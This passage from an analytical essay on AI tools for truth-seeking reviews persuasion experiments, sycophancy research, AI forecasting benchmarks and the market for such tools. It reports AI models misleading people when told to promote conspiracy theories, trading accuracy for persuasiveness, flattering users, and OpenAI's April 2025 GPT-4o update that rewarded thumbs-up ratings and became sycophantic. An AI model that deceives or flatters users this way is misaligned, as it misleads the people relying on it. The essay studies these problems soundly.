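| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

Each shift is uncertain by a few points, so the scores close to zero could easily be chance. When the AI was allowed to lie, it misled people about as easily as it informed them.

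A simple instruction to argue truthfully cut GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its power to debunk them roughly intact. Part of the reason is that in about 15 per cent of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as told, and often argued against it. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when researchers told it to promote one, and belief fell by 14 points.

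The truthful instruction also shows the limits of checking claims one by one. GPT-4o could still persuade people of a false theory with mostly accurate facts, by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. Similarly, an adviser might correctly tell the councillor that forty shops closed in the year after a neighbouring city introduced its charge, but not mention that forty had closed the year before. She could check the figure and still be misled about the charge's effect.

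The truth had a clear advantage only in what people said they would share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking made people much less willing to share posts that supported the theory, while promotion made them only slightly more willing. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they say in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, AI may do less harm to public debate than to private belief, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than real posts.

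### Persuasion by volume

The councillor's question is closer to ordinary politics than to conspiracy theories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

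Presenting lots of facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time with the fact-heavy strategy, against 78 per cent with other strategies. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would persuade a user most, and used it to select replies. Selecting replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

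The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more or less persuasive. So a developer who rewards only persuasion will probably get a less accurate model, but one who also measures accuracy may be able to avoid this.

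*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Among the human persuaders were 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the policy issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

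AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters they had coached.

The people on the receiving end were very bad at spotting errors. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. False claims were also just as likely as true ones to make them feel they had learned a lot.

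This makes the test of whether a user can check the reasons harder to pass than it first appears. Nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, even if each has a source. An adviser that gave the councillor three claims at a time, and waited while she looked at the evidence, would probably persuade her less and leave her better able to judge. The experiment supports only the prediction that she would be persuaded less, because it measured how far people's opinions moved and not whether slower conversations led to better opinions.

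When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an adviser the councillor consults every week, because nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Relying on an adviser that is always wrong

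People might learn from experience which advisers to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which in most conversations was an AI. For some participants, the adviser was right about the first four questions, and for others it was wrong about all four. The researchers then checked whether participants still took its advice on the fifth.

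Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted, following the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Those who never learned the answers showed no sign of being able to tell which AI was reliable. They followed the unreliable one 48 per cent of the time and the reliable one 38 per cent.

Even immediate feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student had little confidence in answering, and 61 per cent let the AI change their minds even after seeing it get four answers in a row wrong. The students recognised that it was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true claims only among people who were already very confident of their answer.

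These conditions were harsher than normal use. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and allowed it to lie, and commercial assistants aren't wrong every time. People also often get these puzzles wrong on their own. But real life is harsher in one respect, because people rarely get feedback. If the councillor votes for the charge and trade falls, she may not find out for a year, and she won't know whether the charge or a recession caused it. A tool whose makers publish its record on past questions would give her some of the feedback she can't collect herself.

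An adviser can help people get better answers without making them better judges. Yang and colleagues list "cognitive offloading", or handing mental work to a machine, among the main ways AI could damage a society's reasoning. They argue that AI allows offloading in a way that earlier technologies did not, and so risks cognitive decline. In the randomised trials mentioned earlier, people who had worked with AI gave up sooner and did worse on their own, which is direct evidence of some loss.

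How much the loss matters depends on whether anyone still needs the skill. Few people miss doing long division by hand, because calculators almost never fail. An AI policy adviser will sometimes fail, and the councillor may be the only person who could notice. If she always follows its advice, she may vote better for years but be unable to tell when it is wrong. A designer might therefore have the adviser ask for her forecast before giving its own. She would keep practising and have something to compare with its answer. This remedy is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

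### Disclosure and different audiences

The 2026 conspiracy experiments come close to a direct test of whether people endorse an AI's influence once they know about it. After an AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the last experiment, the effect of a debunking conversation persisted after corrections. As supporters of the test would hope, mostly honest influence lasted after disclosure, while misleading influence did not. But participants got a rebuttal along with the disclosure, so the result doesn't show that disclosure alone would have been enough.

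Asking users for their opinion before disclosure is much less useful. In the first experiment, people rated the AI that promoted their theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, but across all four experiments, ratings slightly favoured the debunking AI. Jones and colleagues found that flattery had the strongest link with success of all the strategies their advisers used.

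Honest advisers can fail a disclosure test too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was told not to invent evidence and tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. If the councillor learned that her adviser's developer had donated to a party she dislikes, she might reject a good traffic forecast. Her rejection would show that she distrusts the developer, but not whether the forecast is accurate. The test works better if she also gets the evidence and can check the advice against it.

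It is easier to test whether an AI tells everyone the same thing, because researchers don't need to know the right answer. The event brief *Hackathon categories* proposes asking an AI the same question several times with different hints about what the user believes, then having another AI score how far the answers diverge. Finnveden wants independent evaluators to look for subtler signs as well. An adviser might never contradict itself but still become evasive, change its tone or switch sources when a question touches on politics or its developer's profits.

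An adviser can also lean the same way with everybody without anyone intending it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes spoken conversations with an AI about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. People's opinions moved towards "not far enough" even when the AI had no instruction to take a side. When it was told to argue a side, it made a coherent, well-supported case for "not far enough" but tended to hedge or change the subject when arguing for "too far". A councillor who asks for the best case on each side could therefore hear a good argument for one and a weak argument for the other, and wrongly conclude that the first side has more merit.

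### Where the line falls

The experiments give little support for sorting tools by kind, with advisers and forecasters on one side and persuasive chatbots on the other. Costello and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o, both to spread conspiracy theories and to debunk them, and adding one instruction moved its asymmetry score from about +1 to about +6. The distinction therefore depends partly on how a tool is designed. Designers decide whether an adviser has to argue truthfully, how many claims it makes at once, and whether it shows its sources and its record.

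Whether a tool helps or undermines people's thinking also depends on how and where it is used. Even the truthful version of GPT-4o could mislead people when instructed to promote a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the same bad adviser did much more harm when people never learned the correct answers. An adviser that works well for a transport department, which sees traffic counts every week, may serve a councillor poorly if she gets no feedback before the next election.

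An AI policy adviser is harder to test than a forecaster or a source-tracing tool because it mixes facts, forecasts and values in a single conversation. Its traffic forecasts may pass a test, for example, while there may be no agreed standard for judging its advice on fairness. A careful design would separate the facts, forecasts and values so that a councillor knew which parts of the advice had a track record.

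A funder should ask for results from tests of the particular design with people like its intended users, and ask again after every update, because an update can make a model more persuasive and less accurate. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the newer of two GPT-4o versions, released about seven months apart, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

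Good test results also apply only while the original developer controls the tool. The same researchers took a small open model that can run on a laptop and made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by selecting its most persuasive replies. Anyone who releases an honest adviser for others to modify has to expect some of them to make it more persuasive in the same way.

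## Whether the market already supplies truth-tracking tools

A company that builds and tests a truth-tracking tool has to recover the cost, and some customers will gladly pay. A trader loses money on a bad forecast, a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case may face a court penalty, and a scientist can waste a year following up an unsound finding. If customers like these already pay enough to get good tools built, people motivated by safety could work on something else.

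### The optimistic view

AI developers train one general model and sell it to many kinds of customer. A drug company wants a model that finds the relevant evidence, weighs it and notices its own mistakes. Those abilities also help a voter who wonders whether a new tax will raise rents. The customers who most need accuracy would therefore pay to develop it, and everyone else would get it cheaply because answering another question costs very little once the model exists.

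Competition may also discourage bias. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that customers react strongly to any sign of political bias in technology products. He writes that most companies have tried to keep their models neutral after a few well-publicised mistakes by Google and xAI.

New suppliers can also enter the market cheaply. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on a forecasting bot. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Since one person can do this, new suppliers will probably fill profitable gaps in the market quickly.

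The argument that the market already supplies truth-tracking tools is strong for any ability that paying customers want and can check. It is weaker for abilities that matter to the public but not to those customers, and for abilities that nobody can check.

### What is on sale

Anyone can already use research assistants that search for material and write reports with references, such as Elicit and the "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours is impressed by how quickly these tools turn huge amounts of information into coherent conclusions, though those conclusions may still be wrong.

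Several companies sell forecasts. Alexander tried a service from the start-up FutureSearch, which adds research steps and tools to an existing AI model. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, he got an answer of 7 per cent with an explanation and 212 sources, more than most users will read. A rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

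Forecasts have become much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has released a tool called Autocast that will attempt almost any question. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* includes examples such as the chance of a war between the United States and China and the chance that AI kills 80 per cent of humanity by 2100. Autocast gives a probability for both, although Metaculus has no record of past successes on questions like the one about AI.

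Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, a founder of Preseen told AFP in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But demand has spread beyond finance. Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop, and it has worked for the British government. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that there was much less commercial pressure to predict things other than markets, which was probably fair then but already looks somewhat dated.

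Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a rule gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Neutrality has a similar weakness. Alexander complains that a model asked for its opinion will at best decline to give one, and at worst work out the user's opinion from earlier chats and repeat it.

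### Forecasting as the test case

The optimistic view should be strongest for forecasting, because customers and rivals can score the product. Early claims that AI had caught up with people often relied on backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that in many of these tests, information about the outcome leaked into the model's research. Live contests avoid this because nobody knows the answers yet.

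ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Some of the questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, where AI systems have a large advantage because they can look up far more information. The others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to score above the superforecasters' median on this second group.

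The comparison has a serious flaw, which the Institute points out. The Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an obvious interest in the outcome, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had stopped taking part two years earlier and that the Institute was comparing AI systems with their past performance. The objection is sound. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

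Good Judgment had also warned against reading too much into early results. Four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but by April three of them had slipped below as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. On market questions, the superforecasters still had a clear lead that month. The measure was the Brier score, the average of

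(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059. That is roughly the difference between saying 80 per cent and saying 76 per cent about events that all go on to happen.

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question, so they can easily do well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore show that both are about as good as the market, rather than that either adds much to it.

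The Metaculus tournaments give a cleaner comparison because people and bots answer the same new questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked ten professional forecasters 99 of the bots' questions and hid their answers so that no bot could copy them. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season.

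| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, then closed most of the gap. The best individual forecasters are still human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of them did in summer. The bots also vary widely in quality, since the combined forecast of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

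The most publicised result came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. On 5 September 2026, Liang's bot became the first AI to win it. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15 per cent. But the cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Its questions also resolve within about four months.

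Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he thought they were close (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He now works with Preseen, which gives him a stake in the question.

This evidence supports the optimistic view for forecasts a few months ahead. Strong commercial demand, low entry costs and public scoring have brought AI forecasters roughly level with the best human ones, and the price of a forecast has collapsed. A research institute and a forecasting website set up the contests that provide the public scoring, and companies that now sell forecasts can use the results to prove that their products work. Buyers of most other epistemic tools have no such results to consult.

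### Forecasts that contests don't cover

The forecasts governments most need are harder to score. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) lists four things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

One is conditional forecasting, such as predicting what will happen to trade if a government bans exports of a technology. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before he wrote and found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI still lagged behind the top superforecasters.

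Causal forecasting is harder still. A government may be more likely to ban exports when relations are already bad, so a forecaster could be right that trade falls after bans without knowing whether the bans cause the fall. The Institute has found a way to study this using a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes. Success in a game wouldn't prove that a system can predict the effects of such changes in a real economy.

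Predictions about AI itself have a poor record. According to Alexander, both human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. They usually start from how often something happened in the past, which seems to work badly in a field that changes this fast. There is almost no record for forecasts decades ahead.

Companies sell some of these forecasts anyway. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* that Cassi had replied to his article, saying it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already provided them to paying institutions. Cassi may be right, since its system does very well on ordinary questions, but no public test has yet established the quality of its conditional forecasts.

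### When the benefit goes to other people

Suppose a woman is about to share an article on a local water scare, and a thorough check of its main claim costs $12. The check would save her $10, because she would otherwise buy a filter she doesn't need. A hundred people will read what she shares, and an accurate version would save each of them 10 cents. The check is therefore worth

$10 + (100 × $0.10) = $20

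That is $8 more than it costs. But she pays the whole $12 and gets only $10 of the benefit, so she doesn't buy it. Her hundred readers could cover the $2 gap by paying 2 cents each, and each would still gain. But collecting 2 cents from a hundred strangers would cost more than $2, and each reader would prefer to let the others pay.

Cheaper AI can solve some of this problem. If the price of checking a claim falls to $9 and the check is worth more than that to the person sharing the claim, she will buy it for her own sake and her readers will benefit for free. The price of a good forecast has fallen by far more than in this example, which supports the optimists. But lower prices don't help when the person sharing a claim has almost nothing at stake. Someone who passes on a rumour for fun might value the truth at a few cents, or prefer not to know. Community Notes avoids this problem by relying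 on volunteers and on a platform willing to run the system for free.

Companies may also build something useful to the public and have no reason to publish it. Preseen is trying to score the track records of news pundits to decide which ones its forecasting system should rely on. Newspaper readers would benefit from the same scores. Traders have even more reason to keep their forecasts secret, because a forecast everyone has seen is worth little in the market. Some of what traders know reaches the public through prices, but their reasoning stays private.

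### When buyers can't judge quality

Economists call a product a credence good when buyers have to take its quality on trust even after they have used it. A briefing on an export ban is one example. Unlike someone who buys a kettle, a minister who buys the briefing may never find out whether it was any good, because she can't see what would have happened if she had decided differently.

Trust of this kind can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a careful briefing is worth $100,000 to the minister and a careless one $20,000, and half of the companies on offer are careful. If she can't tell them apart, she will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a careful briefing costs $70,000 to produce, the careful companies will leave the business. Only careless ones will remain, and a sensible buyer will then offer no more than $20,000. Real companies can resist this process by building a reputation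 or submitting to independent tests, but both remedies require somebody who can judge the work.

Even scored forecasts are hard for a single customer to judge. With 99 questions, Metaculus couldn't distinguish the accuracy of its ten best bots from that of its professionals. A ministry that asks twenty questions a year could notice a terrible supplier, but it couldn't tell from its own experience which of two decent ones was better. It would have to rely on public contests, which mostly cover other kinds of question. Jones and colleagues found that people who never learned the right answers couldn't identify the reliable AI, which suggests that users' impressions are a poor substitute.

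### When users prefer agreement

The best evidence that the market can reward the wrong thing comes from research on flattery. In March 2026 *Science* published the full version of Cheng and colleagues' work on sycophancy, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In one experiment, participants discussed their own conflicts. In the other two, they imagined themselves in a dispute where an online forum had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering reply felt 62 per cent more in the right than the others in one of these experiments and 43 per cent more in the other.

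Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply detectably weakened the effect of flattery. Flattery had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. This is a problem for anyone who wants to sell an AI adviser on its reputation for objectivity, because that reputation would make its flattery more harmful.

The preference for flattering answers held across all three experiments, and Fortune (2026) reports a 13 per cent difference in willingness to return. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says that users know models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026). Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that the flattering model mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may help explain why its users became less willing to apologise.

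People's behavior is stronger evidence than what they say about returning to a chatbot, and OpenAI's experience in April 2025 provides some evidence of that behavior. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days found that it was flattering users, encouraging their anger and endorsing impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

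During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria, including whether they are correct and whether users like them. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns and launched the update.

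OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Several journalists had already contacted Willison about the story.

Under public scrutiny, OpenAI quickly withdrew a model that users had liked in tests, added sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, and promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good. This is fair evidence for the optimistic view that companies will correct such problems to protect their reputations. But the flattery was obvious enough for people to notice within a weekend. A model that is only slightly too agreeable might earn the same good ratings without attracting complaints, and nobody would withdraw it. OpenAI is also the only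 source for most of this account.

Cheng and colleagues' results appeared in 2026, but the 11 models they tested belong to the GPT-4o generation. They are therefore a poor guide to how much the models on sale in late 2026 flatter people, particularly if other developers learned from OpenAI's mistake. The finding about users is likely to hold for longer, because a new model doesn't change how much people like being told they are right.

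### When attention pays

The way a company earns money can make this problem worse. Suppose a free chatbot shows advertisements and earns a cent for each minute of conversation. A user asks whether her business plan is sound. A frank answer points out the fatal flaw and ends the conversation after three minutes, earning 3 cents. An enthusiastic answer leads to an hour of planning and earns 60 cents. If the company keeps whichever version of the chatbot earns more, it will keep the enthusiastic one, even if nobody there wants to mislead her.

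Subscriptions weaken this incentive because the monthly fee is the same however long a customer spends getting her answer, but they don't remove it because she still has to want to renew. When OpenAI tries new versions on small groups of users, it looks at usage patterns and thumbs-up ratings, so a model that holds people's attention may look better in these tests whatever the source of revenue.

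This mechanism follows from the incentives, and the experiments on flattery make it more plausible, but they don't measure how much it affects accuracy. A good test would compare similar assistants that differ mainly in how their makers earn money.

### When a decision comes up only once

A tool for decisions about AI treaties might cost $10 million to build and test. If twenty governments would each use it once, each would have to pay $500,000 to cover that cost, the first before there was any evidence that the tool worked. A trading company that spends $10 million on a forecaster can use it thousands of times a day and know within months whether it makes money. Investors will usually prefer to fund the forecaster, even if the treaty decisions matter far more to the world.

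80,000 Hours uses COVID-19 vaccines as an example of slow development. By its account, researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Because the virus appeared only in 2019, the example illustrates the problem of rare decisions better than it illustrates delay. For most of those years, there was little profit in preparing for an emergency that hadn't happened, but money arrived quickly once the pandemic began. A treaty negotiation that lasts a few weeks may end before the market can react in that way.

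Even willing users may reject advice on unusual questions, so companies may not be able to sell much of it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One estimated 1 per cent and the other 2.2 per cent. Many people he works with are working towards such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may well be right, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time their forecasts conflicted with his own view.

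The optimist's best reply is that governments don't need a tool of their own if they can buy access to one that traders have already paid for. Mantic's work for the British government suggests that this happens. Such a tool should work well for questions that resemble a trader's, such as next quarter's oil price, but less well for a decision whose main effects are ten years away, because traders have little reason to pay for skill at predicting that far ahead.

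The market is also slow to supply some tools even though nothing permanently prevents it from doing so. Forethought argues that money and talent are still flowing into AI because opportunities outnumber the people pursuing them, so even a profitable tool may not be built right away. The delay is now short in forecasting, where Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Even where such delays exist, a safety-motivated project may not be able to usefully shorten them.

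### Which tools the market supplies

| Kind of tool | Supply in late 2026 | Firmness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts up to a few months ahead | Good: several competing sellers, low prices, accuracy close to that of the best people | Firm. Two organisations' contests agree broadly, though the human scores on ForecastBench are old |
| Research assistants that cite sources | Good: widely available from large companies | Firm that they are on sale, weak on how often their sources support their claims |
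| Everyday assistants that don't flatter | Late: OpenAI corrected obvious flattery after the release, and subtler flattery may remain | Firm that users prefer flattery, weak on how much the newest models flatter |
| Conditional forecasts of what a policy would do | Late: already on sale, without public proof of quality | Moderate. An older test found AI clearly weaker here, and a new one is in preparation |
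| Forecasts of AI progress and of events decades away | Late or hardly at all: systems will give an answer, but with a poor record or none | Moderate for AI progress, very weak for distant events |
| Checks on public claims, for the benefit of other readers | Hardly at all, apart from volunteer systems such as Community Notes | Weak. The economic argument is sound, but nobody has measured the size of the gap |
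| Advisers for rare, high-stakes decisions | Hardly at all, beyond general tools that governments can hire | Weak. It rests on incentives and a few examples |
| Tools for moral reasoning | Hardly at all | Weak. It rests on the judgement of 80,000 Hours that there is much less commercial pressure to build them |

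## How much difference a safety-motivated project makes

A project can fill a gap in the market and still change very little, because a company may release a better tool a few months later, before many people have started using the first. Supporters of epistemic AI accept that this will happen to many projects. The case for funding these projects depends on how long they usually stay ahead of commercial tools, and on whether anything useful remains after they are overtaken.

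### How an effect disappears

Better base models can make a project's work redundant. A team might spend a year writing instructions that make a model look up past cases, consider both sides and check its arithmetic. If the next model does all this without being told, the instructions add nothing. Forethought gives the example of automated translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete.

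Commercial rivals can overtake a project even when base models don't. For example, a small charity may build the first good tool for tracing claims to their sources, and a search company may then add the same feature to a product that most people already use.

A project can also discourage private investment. For example, an investor who is about to back a source-tracing company might learn that a charity offers a free version and invest in something else. Users then get the charity's tool instead of the company's, which is a gain only if the charity's tool is better or arrives sooner. If the charity later closes, they may end up with neither. In a milder version that Forethought describes, companies do less because the charity is doing more, and progress returns to its old path once the charity stops.

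Finally, once AI systems can do most software development, anyone with enough computing power might rebuild in a week what took the team a year.

These effects take time. Forethought suggests that the market might need a year or two to adjust, which leaves a period when the project is still ahead.

### Finnveden's two filters

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposed two filters for finding projects with lasting effects. One, based on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", is to avoid problems that more computation will solve anyway. Sutton, a computer scientist, observed that methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. A project to write down expert forecasters' rules of thumb fails this filter, because a larger model may learn better rules by itself. Software that writes and scores forecasting questions passes, since it can use extra computing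 power to produce more training data.

The other filter is to avoid work that industry already has strong reasons to do. Finnveden's examples include AI agents that can work on a task for longer or use ordinary websites. Both abilities would greatly improve epistemic tools, but companies will build them anyway. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) used similar reasoning in its *Request for Proposals*. It expected companies to stop AI research assistants from inventing academic papers and court cases, because customers care about such errors, so it wanted to fund work on subtler errors and biases that wouldn't hurt sales.

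The two filters conflict because AI companies have the most computing power, so they are best placed to do the work that the bitter lesson favours. Only a fairly narrow set of projects would benefit from more computation but not interest these companies. Finnveden's partial answer is to place some projects inside AI companies, or to keep in close touch with people there. If an outside team falls behind, company staff who admired its work might then start their own version.

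Forecasting offers some evidence on how well the filters work. Metaculus now runs MiniBench, a contest with automatically written questions that resolve quickly, much as Finnveden had suggested. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 54 per cent of the bot builders surveyed found it useful for improving their bots. Other teams trained small open models on questions with known outcomes. These approached the accuracy of the previous generation of commercial models, but most didn't match the best available. So passing the first filter didn't protect them from being overtaken.

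A project also has to apply the second filter more than once. In 2024 it was reasonable to think companies would neglect most forecasting outside finance, but two years later several were selling it. Neither filter covers whether anyone will use the tool.

### What can outlast the tool

Forethought thinks it can be worth improving a tool even when the next generation of models is certain to make the improvement obsolete, because an important decision may be made before then.

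The advantage of an early start can also grow over time. A forecaster that has been running for a year has a year of scored predictions, which a new rival can't quickly acquire. Its makers have learned skills they can use on the next model, and its success may attract investors. People may also keep using the first tool they come to trust. Forethought worries about this lock-in but points out that some tool will get the advantage in any case. If the people most worried about lock-in hold back, someone less careful may get it instead.

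Work that depends on human time is harder to recreate later. For example, a team could record researchers' discussions over several years as training data, and AI labour couldn't recreate discussions that nobody had recorded. Finnveden makes a similar point about experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth. Researchers can test an AI on past events by training it only on data from before those events, but they can't make people forget what happened.

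A project can also change what others build. A good demonstration might persuade a government to prepare for AI advice, or an AI company to invest in it. Finnveden noted that such a project can succeed even if its methods fail on later models and a larger organisation overtakes it. He found this argument only somewhat convincing, because leaders may judge AI by how clever it seems overall and ignore demonstrations in particular fields, and because human forecasting had never become widespread despite its record. But he expected AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because people already measure AI's performance with numbers.

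### A worked estimate

Suppose a charity tries to build an AI adviser for governments. If it succeeds, its tool arrives six months before an equally good commercial one. One decision that the tool could inform will come at a random time in the next 36 months, and the whole of the charity's lead falls within that period. The project succeeds with probability 0.3. If it succeeds and the decision comes during its lead, officials use its advice with probability 0.2. The chance that the project informs the decision is

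0.3 × 0.2 × 6/36 = 0.01

or 1 per cent. If the lead lasts only two months, the chance falls to 0.33 per cent.

All these inputs are guesses. Changing them one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Chance of informing the decision |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00% |
| Lead of 2 months | 0.33% |
| Lead of 24 months | 4.00% |
| Probability of use 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Probability of use 0.4 | 2.00% |

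Doubling the probability of use helps as much as doubling the lead, and it may be easier. A small team can't control when OpenAI releases its next model, but it can spend months working with the officials it hopes to advise.

Slow adoption can also shorten the lead. Suppose the charity's tool is ready six months before the commercial one, but officials take four months to start using it. The lead shrinks to two months if the ministry already uses the company's other products and can switch the new one on overnight. If the commercial tool would also take four months to adopt, the lead is still six months.

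The model covers only whether officials use the advice, not whether it improves their decision, and bad advice could make the decision worse. The model also counts no value from the project after the commercial tool arrives, and assumes that officials would have had no useful AI help before then. If they already had a fairly good general assistant, the true gain is smaller. The gain might be larger if the project's tool informs several decisions. The model also leaves out whatever the charity's staff would have done otherwise.

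The largest omission is probably the effect on other developers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the charity's work leads a large company to release its own adviser three months early, and a 50 per cent chance that officials use the company's tool if the decision comes in those three months. This adds

0.1 × 0.5 × 3/36 = 0.0042

or about 0.4 per cent. That is less than the direct effect of a six-month lead but slightly more than the direct effect of a two-month lead. These numbers are also invented. They show that a team likely to lose its lead quickly may do more good by demonstrating what is possible than by competing for users.

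### Elicit: a long lead at an early date

Three cases give some idea of how long leads last. Elicit had the longest lead of the three. It was helping people find and summarise academic papers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google released its Deep Research agent in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own in February 2025. By this rough measure, Elicit was ahead of the largest companies for more than two years, although smaller companies began offering AI search with citations during that time.

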